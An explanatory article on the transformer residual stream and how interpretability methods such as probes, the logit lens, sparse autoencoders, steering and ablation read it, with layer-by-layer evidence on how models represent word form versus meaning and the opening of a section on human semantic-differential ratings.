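# What the residual stream of a transformer encodes about meaning, emotion and character

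## The residual stream and how its contents are read

The residual stream is the set of vectors that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, carries from its first layer to its last. There is one vector, or list of numbers, for each piece of text in the input. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds something to them, and the final vector determines which word the model predicts next. The vectors in between hold intermediate results. Researchers have searched them for information about what words mean, which emotion a passage expresses, whether a statement is true, what a character in a story believes, and what personality the model displays when it talks to a user.

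A simple calculation on the vector might recover the emotion of a passage even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its next word, or if the vectors don't arrange emotions the way people's ratings do. It is easy to confuse the claims that the information is present, that the model uses it, and that its arrangement matches human ratings. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the field's methods differ mainly in which claim they can support.

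### A sum that grows layer by layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately by multiplying it by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The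 higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

Write h for the vector at one position. A layer does this to it:

```
h ← h + Attention(norm(h))
h ← h + MLP(norm(h))
```

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard length, so that a block responds to the direction of h and hardly at all to its size. (The attention block also takes in the normalised vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) Neither block replaces h; each adds to it. Write a for the output of an attention block and m for that of an MLP block, and the vector after L layers is

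```
h_final = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L
```

At an earlier layer, the same formula holds with fewer terms. The terms are not independent, since m₂ depends on what a₁ added, but the stream at any depth is exactly the sum of the terms up to that point, so one can identify what each block added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which responds to some directions and not others, and writes to the stream by adding a vector. So a block in layer 20 can read something that a block in layer 3 added, even if the sixteen layers in between do nothing with it. The product of the earlier block's output matrix and the later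 block's input matrix gives the strength of the connection between them.

Attention is the only route by which content gets from one token to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and what one head adds at position i is

```
Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V h_j
```

where h_j is the (normalised) vector at position j. The weights A_ij fix how much position i takes from position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate matters. They also believe that the stream at a token often sets aside room for content about other tokens, so the vector above a word is not simply a vector for that word.

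In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave several models sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", drawing the subject and object from 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five. They kept only the vector at the full stop, and simple classifiers recovered the subject, verb and object from it with high accuracy. The embedding of a full stop contains nothing about actors or chefs, so attention must have carried the content there. Anyone looking for an emotion or a belief in the stream therefore has to choose which token to read as well as which layer.

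A block's output stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some do, in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights and so cancel what the neurons detect. They studied very small models (two layers at most, without MLP blocks) and set aside normalisation, which qualifies the claim that content persists. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, points out that the stream's magnitude grows roughly in proportion to depth. An early contribution keeps its absolute size but becomes a smaller share of the total, and blocks receive only the normalised total.

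### A stream of three numbers

For example, suppose the stream at some position starts at (1, 0, 0), the attention block adds (0, 2, 0), and the MLP block adds (0, 1, 1). Suppose also that the direction (0, 1, 0) tracks whether the passage is sad. The projection of the stream onto that direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding the products.

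| Stage | Stream | Projection onto (0, 1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.89 |
| After MLP | (1, 3, 1) | 3 | 0.90 |

The projection goes from 0 to 2 to 3. Because the stream is a sum, the final 3 is exactly 0 from the embedding plus 2 from attention plus 1 from the MLP. The first coordinate is still 1, but the vector's length has grown from 1 to about 3.3, so that coordinate's share after normalisation has dropped from 1 to 0.3.

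The example's "sadness" direction lies exactly along the second coordinate, but there is no reason to expect this in a real model. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, and get a model with identical behaviour. If we rotate the first two coordinates in the example by 45 degrees, the stream after attention becomes roughly (−0.71, 2.12, 0) and the sadness direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71, 0), but the projection is still 2. This is why researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in individual coordinates. The neurons inside an MLP block are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to have meanings of their own.

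Trained models don fully match the theory, because in many of them a few stream coordinates take values far larger than all the others. A likely cause is the Adam optimiser, commonly used in training, which scales updates coordinate by coordinate and so does not treat all rotations of the space alike. These large coordinates can dominate any comparison between raw vectors, so careful studies subtract the average vector or rescale the coordinates before comparing vectors.

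### Methods of reading

In nearly every study, researchers begin by running the model on many texts and saving the vector at a chosen layer and token position. This vector is called an activation, and the space of all values it can take at that layer is the activation space. Studies differ in the arithmetic they then apply to the activations.

The simplest thing to do with two groups of texts, say sad and neutral ones, is to subtract their averages:

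```
v = mean(h over sad texts) − mean(h over neutral texts)
```

This difference-of-means vector v is a direction, and the projection v·h scores any new text. The method needs no training and hardly any tuning. But v contains every average difference between the two groups. If the sad texts are also longer, or more often in the first person, v is partly a direction for length or for the first person, and only better-matched texts will remove that.

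A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property it computes

```
p = σ(w·h + b)
```

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p matches the labels. For a graded property, such as how pleasant a word is, the probe leaves out σ and predicts the number w·h + b directly. A probe can discount coordinates that merely vary together with the property, which an average cannot. It can also find patterns that aren't there. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 labelled texts, some weighted sum will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by coin toss. Only accuracy on texts that the probe has not seen counts, and a good study also trains the same probe on shuffled labels or on some rival property for comparison.

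If a probe or a projection recovers a property, the property is linearly accessible. A failure is harder to interpret, because the choice of labels may be the cause. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example involving a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels instead marked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had encoded the state of the board, but the first labels didn't match how it was encoded.

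To compare two vectors, studies mostly use cosine similarity,

```
cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)
```

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites, whatever the lengths. The table above shows how it can diverge from a projection: the MLP block raised the projection by half, from 2 to 3, and left the cosine almost where it was, since it had written in another direction too. Cosines near zero deserve less attention than they often get. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that even vectors for randomly chosen concepts come out nearly perpendicular. That two concept vectors are perpendicular is what one would expect by default.

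All of these start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. Principal component analysis starts from the vectors alone. One subtracts the mean μ from a set of n activations, forms the covariance matrix, and finds its eigenvectors:

```
C = (1/n) Σ (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ        C u_k = λ_k u_k
```

The first principal component u₁ is the direction along which the activations vary most, u₂ is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Component k accounts for a share of the variance equal to λ_k divided by the sum of all the λ. Elhage and colleagues used the method to show that in models with large d, embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space for other content. When the inputs are 50 emotion words and the first component runs from pleasant to unpleasant, that is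 more striking than a successful probe for pleasantness, because the analysis used no labels. Researchers still chose the words, though, and they have to interpret the ordering to name the component.

The last method borrows the model's own output machinery. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate vector, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

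```
scores at layer l = W_U · norm(h_l)
```

Applying the final norm and the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer ranks the vocabulary tokens at every depth, which shows how a prediction forms. Because the stream is a sum of block outputs, a token's score is also a sum with one term for each block, apart from the rescaling by the final norm. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a researcher can therefore find which component writes the answer into the stream as well as the layer where it becomes visible. Middle layers may, however, hold content in a form that the unembedding does not fit, a problem that *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls basis drift. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small linear adjustment for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, a later, related method, replaces the training with an average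 over the model's own derivatives, as *MicroLens* (2026) describes.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defends the plain logit lens against these refinements. The lens isn't trained to find anything in particular, so it can't pick up accidental patterns as a probe can. But it measures fit with one fixed projection, so it misses whatever is linearly accessible in other directions, such as a psychological property with no obvious token in the vocabulary.

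### More features than dimensions

A model with a stream of 4,096 numbers keeps track of more than 4,096 features, so they cannot all have perpendicular directions. The accepted explanation is superposition, in which the model stores features as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In two dimensions, even three directions spread as widely as possible interfere strongly with one another, but in thousands of dimensions the number of directions with small mutual cosines is enormous. Each active feature slightly changes the readings for all the others, which does little harm as long as only a small fraction of the features is active at once. The standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which *CBMAS* (2026) credits with showing how features can overlap in the stream.

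Elhage and colleagues had given a reason to expect crowding the year before. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as do the last 25, and everything that passes between the two halves must go through the stream. Because of this crowding, a projection never isolates one feature cleanly. A modest score on a sadness direction may come from a little sadness or from several unrelated features that each overlap slightly with that direction.

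Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate overlapping features without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained on a great many activations. It turns h into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W_enc h + b), where ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec f + c. Training minimises the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the size of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero. Each nonzero entry adds a multiple of one column of W_dec to the rebuilt activation, and that column is a candidate feature direction. Early examples include a feature for words beginning with "w" in a 70-million-parameter model and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the bridge feature, the model's output shifted towards the bridge.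 Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods depends on the task. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently outperform plain linear baselines at probing, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at changing a model's behaviour.

### Testing for use

Suppose the third coordinate of the earlier three-number stream, which ended at (1, 3, 1), records whether the text is in British spelling. A probe can read it with 100% accuracy. But if every matrix in the later layers, and the unembedding too, multiplies that coordinate by zero, the model's output will be the same whatever its value, so the model makes no use of the information. This is plausible because the stream carries old content forward by default, so properties of the input can stay readable many layers after the last block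 that used them. A property can also be readable because it correlates with another one that the model does use.

To find out about use, a researcher has to change the stream while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Steering adds a direction:

```
h ← h + α v
```

where α sets the strength. With v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 4, the example stream becomes (1, 7, 1), and if the direction matters for sadness the model's text should turn gloomier. Ablation removes a direction. With v scaled to length 1,

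```
h ← h − (v·h) v
```

which turns (1, 3, 1) into (1, 0, 1). If the model was relying on the direction, it should now do worse at whatever required it. A third intervention, activation patching, replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one from a different prompt.

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't quite show that they depend on it in ordinary text, because a large α pushes the stream to values that ordinary text may never produce. Ablation tests that dependence more directly, but it can miss it. If ablation changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or a later layer may write it again. If ablation changes a great deal, the damage may be general, so a useful control is to remove a random direction of similar size. The most convincing studies find a direction by reading, then steer with it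 and ablate it, and show that the behaviour changes as expected while other behaviour stays the same.

Reading the residual stream and intervening on it seem to be connected in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that the logit lens strongly predicts where steering works. But a correlation across concepts and layers can't establish whether steering will work for a particular concept at a particular layer.

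### The linear representation hypothesis

Projections, linear probes and steering vectors all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Lee and colleagues counted 149 new papers using the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a neural network uses are directions in its activation space, from a weak version, in which some are. One good counterexample would refute the strong version, and researchers have proposed several, including the days of the week. A single confirmed direction is enough to prove the weak version, and no failure to find one can refute it. Someone searching for emotion directions would like to know whether many concepts, rather than all or just some, are directions, and whether the emotion in question is one in the model and layer being studied.

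Lee and colleagues also relay a distinction similar to the one between reading and use. A concept may be linear in the sense that a probe can measure it, or in the sense that adding a vector changes it. They note that the mathematical results connecting these two senses apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding. Most of the psychological findings concern middle layers, which those results don't cover.

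A plain sum of concept vectors can't represent how the concepts are arranged. Zhang and McCoy write the hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n, with one vector for each concept present, and observe that such a sum is the same in any order. The sequence 2, 1, 7 gets the same vector as 2, 7, 1, and "the actor will see the chef" would get the same vector as "the chef will see the actor". They fix this by binding each item to its role before adding, so that actor-as-subject and actor-as-object contribute different vectors. The result is still a sum, and linear probes still work on it. But "the direction for anger" may be too coarse a description when the text has two people in it and only one of them is angry.

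### Models that change the stream

Everything so far assumes a single vector per token and plain addition. That was the nearly universal design until recently, and some large open-weight models released in 2026 have left it. One change makes the stream wider. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, that use manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The state at each token is now a matrix X with several parallel streams as its rows, and a layer F updates it by

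```
X ← B X + C · F(A X)
```

where A blends the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, had found that with an unrestricted B the signal could grow as much as 3,000-fold over the depth of a 27-billion-parameter model. They therefore required the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, which preserves the average across streams. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a variant with four streams. Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another four-stream model, and Raschka gives the same number for the DeepSeek models.

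The other change, described in *Attention Residuals*, replaces the fixed sum with a weighted average. Each block receives an average of the embedding and the earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes separately for every token and block. To save memory, the practical version adds up outputs as usual within about eight groups of layers and applies the weights to the group totals. Moonshot built its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on this design, according to Kimi's announcement, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using it too.

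These changes make "the activation at layer 30" ambiguous. With parallel streams, a researcher must choose whether to read a single stream, all of them together, or the blend that the layer receives. With weighted averages, a direction can be strong in one block's input, faint in the next and strong again later, even though no block has overwritten it.

The early evidence on parallel streams comes from models far smaller than DeepSeek's. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that in small four-stream models one stream ended up with most of the signal and most of the interpretable features, so the old methods would need little change. But Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, found that a model with 781 million parameters relied unequally on two streams with similar contents. After they zeroed both streams,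 restoring one undid 82% of the damage, while restoring the other undid only 67%.

The weights in a weighted average show which earlier outputs each block draws on, but not necessarily how much the model depends on them. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a task of looking up values in a short list. In the MLP blocks, the embedding received less than half the weight of the current group of layers, but cutting off the embedding did five times as much harm as cutting off the current group. The most recently completed group received about 9% of the weight, and cutting it off made no detectable difference.

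## From word form to meaning across the layers

Before the first layer, the residual stream holds little besides word embeddings, so two sentences have similar vectors to the extent that they share words. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested six models layer by layer and found that shared words made sentences' vectors more similar at every depth, and that the middle layers were among the worst at representing meaning. This conflicts with the common account, in which early layers hold word identity and syntax, middle layers hold meaning, and late layers prepare the output. One would expect the vectors to shift from grouping sentences by wording to grouping them by meaning at some depth, because a model usually needs to take account of what a sentence means to predict the next word well.

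### Where the account comes from

This account comes largely from work on BERT, a 2018 Google model. BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides of it. BERT learned by filling in hidden words. Most current language models are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained classifiers on BERT's activations for eight labelling tasks. These ranged from parts of speech to coreference, which is the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. A classifier saw only the vectors of the words it had to label, so anything it knew about the rest of the sentence had to come from those vectors. They let each classifier combine all the layers and recorded which ones it weighted most. They also trained a series of classifiers with access to more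 and more layers and measured what each new layer contributed:

```
gain(l) = score(layers 0 to l) − score(layers 0 to l−1)
```

Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language-processing software performed these steps in the same order.

Later summaries make the finding sound neater for meaning than it was. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, but the information useful for some semantic tasks was spread almost evenly across the network. Individual sentences also departed from the average order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the classifiers first labelled Toronto a place, then relabelled it an organisation after identifying it as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and warned that a probe cannot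 show how a model uses the information the probe finds.

More recent papers give the same account of decoders. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small decoders on an artificial grammar. Probes found local statistics in the first few layers and the most abstract grammatical structure in the middle, while the second half refined the prediction. The grammar's symbols have no meanings, so the result supports the account only for syntax. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that correct answers were easiest to tell from wrong ones at 56 to 70% of depth in five models, and presents this as consistent with the account. But the shallowest setting tested was 60% of depth (layer 9 of 16 in the smallest model), so the experiment could not have detected an earlier peak.

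### Setting words against meaning

Rizwan and colleagues used triplets of texts. Each triplet has an anchor, a paraphrase that expresses the same meaning in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's wording but means something different.

| Test set | What the anchor describes | Change in the paraphrase | Change in the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | where Justin Fleming was "originally from" | "native to" replaces "originally from" | another person's name replaces Fleming's |
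| SugarCrepe++, changed relation | a motorcycle parked inside a building | the building becomes the subject of the sentence | "outside" replaces "inside" |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped objects | a child with a spoon in hand, looking at a cupcake | the two actions come in the opposite order | the spoon and the cupcake trade places |

They used 5,000 CounterFact items, with 25 triplets each, and all 4,752 items of SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions. The swapped-object items are in principle the hardest, because the anchor and distractor contain exactly the same words, so a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for both.

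The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each as a base model and a post-trained one, and two models that their developers had trained specifically to produce vectors for whole texts, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. At each layer, Rizwan and colleagues turned a text into one vector, either by averaging over its tokens (mean pooling) or by taking the last token alone. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and counted a triplet as a success if the anchor and paraphrase were the closest pair:

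```
dist(anchor, paraphrase) < dist(anchor, distractor)
dist(anchor, paraphrase) < dist(paraphrase, distractor)
```

If the three distances were in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed. A rate below that means that wording outweighs meaning.

With mean pooling, the success rate of the general-purpose models often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off in the upper ones. With the last token, it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same middle layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors with any reliability, and even they often failed on SugarCrepe++. Base and post-trained models performed similarly in the first half of the network, but the post-trained models improved faster after that. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. On SugarCrepe++, they did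 well when the main object changed but struggled when only an attribute or relation changed.

Rizwan and colleagues measured how well word identity survives by training a linear map at each layer from a token's activation to the model's own input embeddings, then checking whether the nearest embedding was the right one. Accuracy was high at first, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. They measured meaning with MTEB, a standard collection of tasks for text vectors. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose from the early layers, dipped at 40 to 60% of depth, and recovered towards the top, while reranking scores stayed flat and clustering scores rose unevenly. The dip also appeared in a separate test on single words, in which a linear probe had to identify the sense of an ambiguous word.

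Word overlap misleads most where word identity is hardest to read. This is possible because a probe has to recover one exact token from a large vocabulary, while a distance compares the two vectors as a whole. Two sentences that share most of their words can therefore have similar vectors even if no linear map recovers each word. A few very large coordinates could also distort the distances, since the researchers rescaled the vectors but did not subtract their average. Such distortion can't be the whole explanation, because the sag also appears in the classification tasks, where a trained probe can give those coordinates less weight.

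A model-editing experiment bears on whether overlap in wording affects the model's behaviour. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 changes to the facts stored in Llama-3-8B, then gave the model prompts about unrelated facts. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts that resembled the edited ones in wording, and for 49.3% of prompts with different wording. The edits therefore affected similarly worded prompts more often, but most of the unintended changes occurred regardless of wording. The experiment changed the model's weights rather than its activations, and doesn't show that the middle-layer dip has any effect.

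### The case for the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provide the main recent support for the common account in *Layer by Layer*. They tested vectors from every layer of several models, including decoders and BERT, on 32 MTEB tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

The claim that some intermediate layer beats the last is weaker than the claim that the middle is best. It holds even if the best layer is the second to last, and picking the best of dozens of layers gives the chosen layer some advantage by luck. Rizwan and colleagues found that their models usually peaked in the last few layers but not always at the very last, which supports the weaker claim but not the stronger one. The mix of tasks may partly explain the disagreement about the middle, because an average over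 classification, clustering and reranking combines tasks whose scores dip with tasks whose scores don't.

Skean and colleagues explain the strength of the middle layers by compression. Their measure, prompt entropy, describes how varied the token vectors within one text are. One forms the matrix of dot products between all pairs of tokens, scales its eigenvalues μ to sum to 1, and computes

```
H = − Σ μ_i log μ_i
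```

For a text of 20 tokens, H ranges from 0, when all the vectors are the same, to log 20, when they are perpendicular and equally long. In the decoder Pythia, H dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again, while in BERT it stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that the decoder's middle layers discard noise and keep what matters.

Rizwan and colleagues found the same drop in entropy, but their models did badly in the layers where it occurred, and represented meaning better only once entropy had begun to rise. The performance of KaLM, which its developers had switched to bidirectional attention, dipped similarly while its entropy stayed nearly constant. Compression therefore doesn't seem to guarantee that vectors capture meaning well, or to explain why some capture it badly.

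### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, approached the question geometrically, using intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the set locally without losing much information. For example, a coiled wire takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. Principal component analysis would need all three dimensions to describe the coil because it doesn't allow for curved shapes.

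One can estimate it from distances between neighbours. If points fill a d-dimensional shape evenly, the number of points within distance r of any one of them grows as r to the power d. The neighbour of rank 2k is then only slightly further away than the neighbour of rank k when d is large:

```
r_2k / r_k ≈ 2^(1/d)        so        d ≈ log 2 / log(r_2k / r_k)
```

A ratio of 2 means one dimension, 1.41 means two, and 1.07 means about ten. The widely used TwoNN estimator compares only the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which makes it sensitive to noise. Cheng and colleagues used a generalisation called GRIDE, which fits the dimension d to the ratios for all points by maximum likelihood and lets k vary. Distances to very close neighbours mostly reflect noise, and distances to far ones mostly reflect the curvature of the shape, so the team looked for a range of k over which the estimate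 was stable.

They applied this to the last-token activations of 20-token sequences in five 32-layer decoders. The activations had 4,096 dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten. In most models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and ended by layer 20, while in Meta's OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. Shuffled text produced no such rise in the middle layers, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak depends on learned processing of real language.

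Cheng and colleagues then used probes to find out what changed at the peak. As the dimension rose, the probes became less accurate at identifying sentence length and which words a sentence contained, though accuracy on word content partly recovered afterwards. Accuracy at detecting scrambled word order, or a word that made no sense in its sentence, reached its maximum during the peak and mostly stayed there. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity followed the same pattern. The loss and partial recovery of word content agree well with the token-identity probe results in the lexicality study. The plateau for meaning does not match the drop found in that study, but Cheng and colleagues' linguistic probes were small nonlinear networks, which can use information that a distance measure or a linear probe would miss.

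Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and prediction error. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three sets of text.

The same layers can have high intrinsic dimension and low prompt entropy because the two measures are applied to different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy measures variation among the tokens of one text, while Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of thousands of texts. If every token takes in more of its context, the tokens within a text may become more alike while the texts come to differ from one another in more ways.

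The peak in dimension also depends on the input and on where one measures it. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and found that the dimension of the MLP blocks' output clearly rose and then fell across the layers, while that of the residual stream changed more gradually. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded activations while models wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems and found that the dimension fell in the middle layers.

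Even so, their results support part of the common account. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A probe trained on one set of words recognised the rule in the other set best when given what the middle layers wrote, and the visible word was harder to identify at the same depth. In Qwen3, the attention heads that did most to combine information were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing such heads from Gemma 3 reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random. This is evidence that Gemma 3 uses the combined information to reason over several steps, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of sentence meaning.

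### Why the best layer moves

No single depth seems to be best for reading meaning. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared 25 mostly small models, most of them encoders, on 13 datasets. With mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. With the CLS token, which many encoders place at the start to summarise the text, the best layer came late in 66.8% of runs. The CLS token contains information about the other words only after attention has moved it there, whereas an average includes every word from the first layer.

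The best layer also depends on the task. Much text can be classified by word choice alone. A film review containing "dreadful" is probably negative, for example, so a layer that still represents individual words well will do fine. Rizwan and colleagues designed their triplets to make word choice alone insufficient, so it isn't surprising that the best layers for them came later. In Batra and colleagues' data, 42.2% of classification runs peaked in the first third of the layers, while comparisons between sentences more often peaked in the middle or late layers.

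In a decoder, the last token is a natural choice for representing a text because only it can attend to the whole text, but the model also has to use that position to predict the next token. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026), which compared ways to score speech transcripts, found that last-token vectors were generally worse than averaged ones, except in models specialised for embeddings. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that intermediate layers of Qwen3-14B were best for prompt tokens but lost that advantage for tokens the model had generated itself. It measured similarity to the vectors of an image model, which only indirectly reflects the meaning of a sentence.

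Even within one sentence, words change at different depths. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, estimated intrinsic dimension separately for each part of speech in two encoders and two decoders. Function words such as "the", "she" and "of" tended to expand into more dimensions, and contract again, earlier than content words. In the decoder Gemma-2-2B, function words peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peaked later. The pattern was less orderly in Llama-3.2-3B, where pronouns and determiners peaked again as late as layer 19. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a function word contributes mainly a relation to other words, so its vector changes as the model computes that relation. A classifier given only these geometric measurements distinguished function words from content words with 88% accuracy, against 59%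 for a shuffled control. Mean pooling at a given layer therefore averages the vectors of words at different stages of processing.

Brain data can test these layer patterns without relying on language benchmarks. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used fMRI scans of eight people looking at 906 photographs and fed written descriptions of the photographs to language models. They trained linear regressions to predict activity in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places from the models' internal representations. Prediction was best just after the last high-dimensional phase, at layers 26 to 29 of Qwen3 Embedding and layers 31 to 35 of KaLM, roughly 65 to 80% of the way through. The same layers best matched the participants' own judgements of which pictures were similar. This fits the late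 recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found in the same two models better than it fits a peak in the middle. However, the evidence is only that the curves line up in two models, and the similarity patterns of place-selective areas matched best at later layers, 31 and 46.

### What it means for content to accumulate

Each block adds to the stream, so we can describe meaning as accumulating with depth. In the simplest case, word identity stays in the stream but makes up a shrinking share of it, so it has less effect on the distance between vectors, even if a probe can still detect it.

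Later blocks can also reduce content that earlier blocks wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that the outer layers of Qwen3-8B-Base mostly reinforced directions already in the stream, while the middle layers wrote more at right angles to those directions or against them. After the peak in intrinsic dimension, the probe can read word content again. Later blocks may have rewritten that content, perhaps in preparation for output, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, or it may have been there all along in a form the probe read poorly.

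The same process can look like growth or loss depending on the method. The classifiers that Tenney and colleagues trained on layers 0 to l had access to every earlier layer, so apart from overfitting, their scores could not fall as l increased. A probe trained on layer l alone can use only the information still present there, so its score can fall. Applying a direction from layer 10 at layer 20 is an even stricter test, because it misses content that a later block has rewritten in another direction.

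Attention moves information between tokens, so the layer at which a study finds information can depend on which token it reads. Suppose the model computes at layer 8, on the word "Toronto", that the word refers to a team, and an attention head copies this to the last token at layer 15. A study that reads only the last token will first find this information at layer 15, seven layers after it appeared on "Toronto". Researchers have to intervene to tell whether a layer computed the information or only received it. For example, they can block the last token's attention to "Toronto" at layer 15 and check whether the information still arrives.

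## Human ratings of words and the semantic axes of Llama

In a semantic differential, a psychological test from the 1950s, people rate a word on scales that run between opposite adjectives, such as soft and hard. Someone might place "father" close to happy, a little nearer to hard than to soft, and halfway between slow and fast. The ratings capture what a word suggests to people rather than its dictionary definition, so people can meaningfully rate how cruel a tornado is. If the residual stream has directions that correspond to the same scales, researchers can compare a model with people word by word and check whether the scales relate to one another in the model as they do in human ratings.

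### Three factors in human ratings

Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, had 100 students rate 20 concepts, among them "lady", "boulder" and "tornado", on 50 seven-step scales. They correlated every scale with every other and looked for a few underlying factors. The largest was evaluation (good-bad, beautiful-ugly), which accounted for 34% of the variance in the ratings, followed by potency (strong-weak, large-small) with 8% and activity (fast-slow, active-passive) with 6%. Together the three explained just under half of the variance in individual students' ratings, which are noisy. Surveys that average many people's ratings of each word usually find that three factors explain more than half.

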